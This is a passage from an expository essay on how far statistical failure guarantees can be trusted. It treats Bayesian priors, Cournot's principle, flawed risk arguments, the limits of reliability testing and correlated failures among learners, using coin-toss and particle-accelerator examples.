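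For a particular true value, however, a Bayesian's conclusions may be right far less often. Suppose a learner gives the 0.4 coin a prior of 1 percent and the 0.6 coin a prior of 99 percent. Even ten tails in ten tosses give a likelihood ratio of only 58, which is too small to overcome this prior, so the learner will answer "0.6" whatever the tosses show. By its own prior it is right 99 percent of the time, but it is always wrong when the coin is the 0.4 coin.

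Pawitan and colleagues look for an answer between the two. They prove that, under technical conditions, confidence levels calculated from the full likelihood leave no relevant subsets, so a non-Bayesian can use them as betting prices. The calculation closely resembles a Bayesian one, but its "prior" comes from the data and the method rather than from the learner's beliefs.

### Bad luck or a wrong model?

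A negative upper limit for a mass might result from an unlucky measurement or from instrument errors larger than the physicist assumed. Cousins argues for testing the model as a whole separately from estimating a quantity on the assumption that the model is true. The simple upper limit mixes these two tasks, so evidence against the model appears as an extremely tight limit on the mass.

The same confusion can arise with coins. If the learner with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins sees 30 heads in a row, the likelihood ratio is about 190,000 in favor of the 0.6 coin, and the learner becomes nearly certain of it. But even that coin gives 30 heads in only about one of every 4.5 million runs of 30 flips. A likelihood ratio only compares the hypotheses in the model with each other, so it can be enormous even when all of them fit the data poorly.

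To judge whether the model is wrong, the learner needs an alternative and some idea of how plausible that alternative was beforehand. Suppose a coin has a one-in-a-billion prior chance of being double-headed, and is fair otherwise. Each head doubles the odds that the coin is double-headed.

| Heads in a row | Chance of this with a fair coin | Probability that the coin is double-headed |
|---|---|---|
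| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 52% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 99.9% |

If about one coin in a billion is double-headed, then after 20 heads in a row, a lucky streak from a fair coin is still about a thousand times as likely as a double-headed coin, even though a significance test would firmly reject the fair coin. After 30 heads, the two explanations are about equally likely. If one coin in a thousand were double-headed, ten heads would be enough to make them about equally likely. The streak's probability under the fair-coin model therefore has to be weighed against the prior probability of the alternative.

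The learner can usually find out more by collecting fresh data, because good or bad luck rarely continues into a new sample. After 30 heads, it should expect the next toss to be heads with probability 76 percent. A tail would rule out the double-headed coin, and the learner would have to conclude that the first 30 tosses were luck or that something else was wrong. Ten more heads would make luck a very poor explanation.

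A learner can infer from a streak of heads that a coin is double-headed only if it has considered that possibility. If it gives the double-headed coin a prior probability of zero, it will treat any streak as luck. A fresh sample can still show that the model predicts badly, but the learner still won't know which assumption to replace.

### Cournot's principle

Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If it does, it discredits the model that gave it the small probability. Anyone who sees 40 heads in a row and stops believing that the coin is fair is applying this principle.

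In *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006), the statistician Glenn Shafer recounts that Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov all thought probability theory needed Cournot's principle to connect it to the world. Jacob Bernoulli's theorem, published in 1713, shows that the share of heads in a long series of tosses is very probably close to the coin's probability of heads. But the theorem only derives one probability from another. To conclude that the share *will* be close, someone has to treat "very probably" as practically certain. A learner that acts on a guarantee likewise treats a failure of probability δ as practically impossible.

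How small a probability must be before it can be ignored depends on what is at stake. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon counted an event as morally certain if its probability was 9,999 in 10,000. Borel thought that a probability of one in a million was negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos.

One objection is that improbable events happen all the time. Every exact sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1.07 billion, and one of these sequences always occurs. If the principle applied to whatever sequence came up, it would discredit every fair coin.

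The words "singled out in advance" are meant to prevent this. Shafer explains them through betting in a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*. Someone who bets $1 at fair odds on a particular sequence of 30 tosses wins more than a billion dollars if it comes up, which makes a strong case against the coin being fair. Pointing to the sequence after the tosses wins nothing. Ville's inequality requires the gambler to bet before each outcome for the same reason.

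Cournot's principle is most useful for events that include very many sequences. *Cournot’s principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) contrasts the tiny probability of each exact sequence with the probability that the frequency is close to its expected value, which approaches one. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads falls between 48 and 52 percent with a probability above 99.99 percent. The principle lets us predict that the share will fall in this range, and a share of 55 percent would be good evidence against the assumption that the coin is fair.

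Thirty heads in a row may be a harder case, because people seldom name the pattern beforehand. But it belongs to a fairly short list of patterns they would have found remarkable, such as all tails or strict alternation. If the list has a thousand entries, the union bound limits the chance that a fair coin produces any of them to about one in a million. The streak is then weaker evidence against a fair coin than its own probability of about one in a billion suggests, though it is still strong.

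Bayesians reach a similar result through the prior. For any irregular sequence, someone can propose a hidden mechanism that forced the coin to land in exactly that order, which would make the sequence certain. There are as many such mechanisms as there are sequences. If their total prior is spread evenly, the mechanism that fits gets only one part in 1.07 billion of it, which exactly cancels its advantage over the fair coin. Observing the sequence therefore does not change the total probability of a hidden mechanism. A double-headed coin is different because its prior is not divided among a billion alternatives.

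The mathematician Maurice Fréchet distinguished a strong form of the principle, that the specified event will not happen on this particular trial, from a weak form, that such events happen rarely in repeated trials. Neyman's reading of a 99 percent interval needs only the weak form. But Shafer points out that a person who acts on one interval needs the strong form, because they assume that what usually happens has happened this time. Kolmogorov thought this assumption reasonable only if the case at hand has no features that set it apart from the others. A reading from the crude scale has such a feature, so Cox's example violates this condition.

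Even the strong form applies only to one event at a time. If a learner relies on a million independent guarantees, each with a failure probability of one in a million, the probability that at least one fails is about 63 percent. The British logician John Venn considered it a common mistake to treat very unlikely events as if they will never happen.

### When the argument is likelier to fail than the method

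The δ in a proof can be as small as anyone likes. For the majority rule, increasing the number of tosses from 691 to 1,037 lowers δ from one in a million to one in a billion. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that whoever recorded the tosses swapped heads and tails. If so, the record of a 0.4 coin would look exactly like that of a 0.6 coin, and the learner would almost certainly be wrong. The learner's overall chance of error is therefore about 1 percent with either number of tosses.

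Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about estimates of catastrophic risk. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The same formula applies to a learner's guarantee. Suppose a theorem bounds the failure probability at one in a billion, but there is a 1 percent chance that its assumptions do not hold, in which case the learner fails 1 percent of the time. The second term is 0.01 × 0.01, so the overall risk is about one in ten thousand, or 100,000 times the proved bound. Improving the bound to one in a trillion would not noticeably reduce the overall risk.

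Ord and colleagues use more optimistic numbers in their example, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Even then, a stated risk of one in a billion rises to about one in a million. If the disaster happened, a flawed argument would be about a thousand times as likely an explanation as the rare event the report described.

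Flaws in published research are common enough to affect how far a stated failure probability can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers in medicine and biology would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for instance, physicists understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15.

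Their main case is the safety of particle accelerators. One analysis put the risk that an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the analysis. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived, however dangerous the universe was. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected argument gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

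*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from a talk at Oxford, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. We could justify taking this as the overall risk only if such arguments go wrong less than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate that is already close to zero, because it can fall almost no further. This is their reply to the objection that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply the analysis to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent would raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

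The weakest part of the calculation is P(X | not A). A mistake in a safety argument does not make an accelerator dangerous, and the chance that a random flaw conceals a catastrophe could be far below one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate, and argue that anyone who wants to rely on a very low value has to defend it separately. For learners, the number is sometimes easy to find and alarmingly high, as with the swapped heads and tails or bandit algorithms that assume the wrong variance.

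If nothing is known about what happens when the assumptions fail, the cautious choice is to assume the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that a system's failure probability is at most one in a billion. If the claim is wrong, the worst case is that the system always fails, so the engineer can claim only that the overall failure probability is at most about 1 percent.

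Adding arguments that do not share assumptions can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Mangano and Steven Giddings did something similar for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that such black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced similar ones that got stuck in the Earth or other bodies. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

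### What testing can confirm

One could run the method many times and count its failures instead of examining the assumptions. This works for moderate failure probabilities but quickly becomes impractical for small ones. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from the fact that if a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it will fail at least once in n trials with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

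The chance of no failures is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−pn) for small p. It falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. So if n trials produce no failures, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

Observing no failures in 300 trials supports a failure probability of at most 1 percent, and observing none in 3 million supports one of at most one in a million. To test a learner's δ, each trial must be a complete run with a new sample, so confirming a δ of one in a billion takes 3 billion separate samples, or 95 years at one sample per second.

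Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test aircraft software that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. The requirement is not excessive, because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

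A Bayesian calculation does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with a certain prior representing complete ignorance, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting a billion more. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants to be confident of a million must be almost that confident before testing begins.

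That belief could come from other evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find each kind limited. If a method of building software has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is 11/12, or about 92 percent. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings that may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but usually not by the several factors of ten needed.

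Computers have since become fast enough to run very long simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the tester must then trust the simulation and the program that decides whether each answer was right. The 3/n rule also assumes that test cases resemble real use and that the failure probability stays constant. If there is a 1 percent chance that this model is wrong, a few billion trials without a failure provide little assurance.

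### Learners that fail together

Engineers often try to reach very low failure probabilities by combining several less reliable systems. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer once in a million inputs, and a majority vote decides. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on the same input only about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli warn that this calculation depends on independence, which testing can hardly confirm. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a more than 90 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

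In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Each version ran on a million inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, which has this effect even if the programmers never influence each other. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, but all the failures occur among the hardest 1 percent of inputs, where each program independently fails a tenth of the time. They then fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all inputs.

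Besides hard inputs, learners can share the sample they learned from. Suppose a thousand learners use a method with a δ of exactly 1 percent. If each draws its own sample, about ten will be misled, and a majority vote will almost certainly be right. If instead one learner draws a sample and someone makes a thousand copies of the result, the average number misled is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that no copy is misled and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. A vote among the copies therefore fails as often as a single learner does, and their agreement is no extra evidence.

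Copies are safer if a single misled learner would cause a disaster. A thousand learners trained on separate samples will almost certainly include a misled one, while a thousand copies of one learner avoid the disaster 99 percent of the time. Separate samples are much safer if the disaster happens only when most of the learners are wrong at once.

Giving each learner a separate sample keeps one unrepresentative sample from misleading them all, but they can still all fail if they rely on the same wrong assumption. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that heads and tails are swapped in every record, a thousand learners, each with its own record of 691 tosses, still have about a 1 percent chance of nearly all naming the wrong coin.
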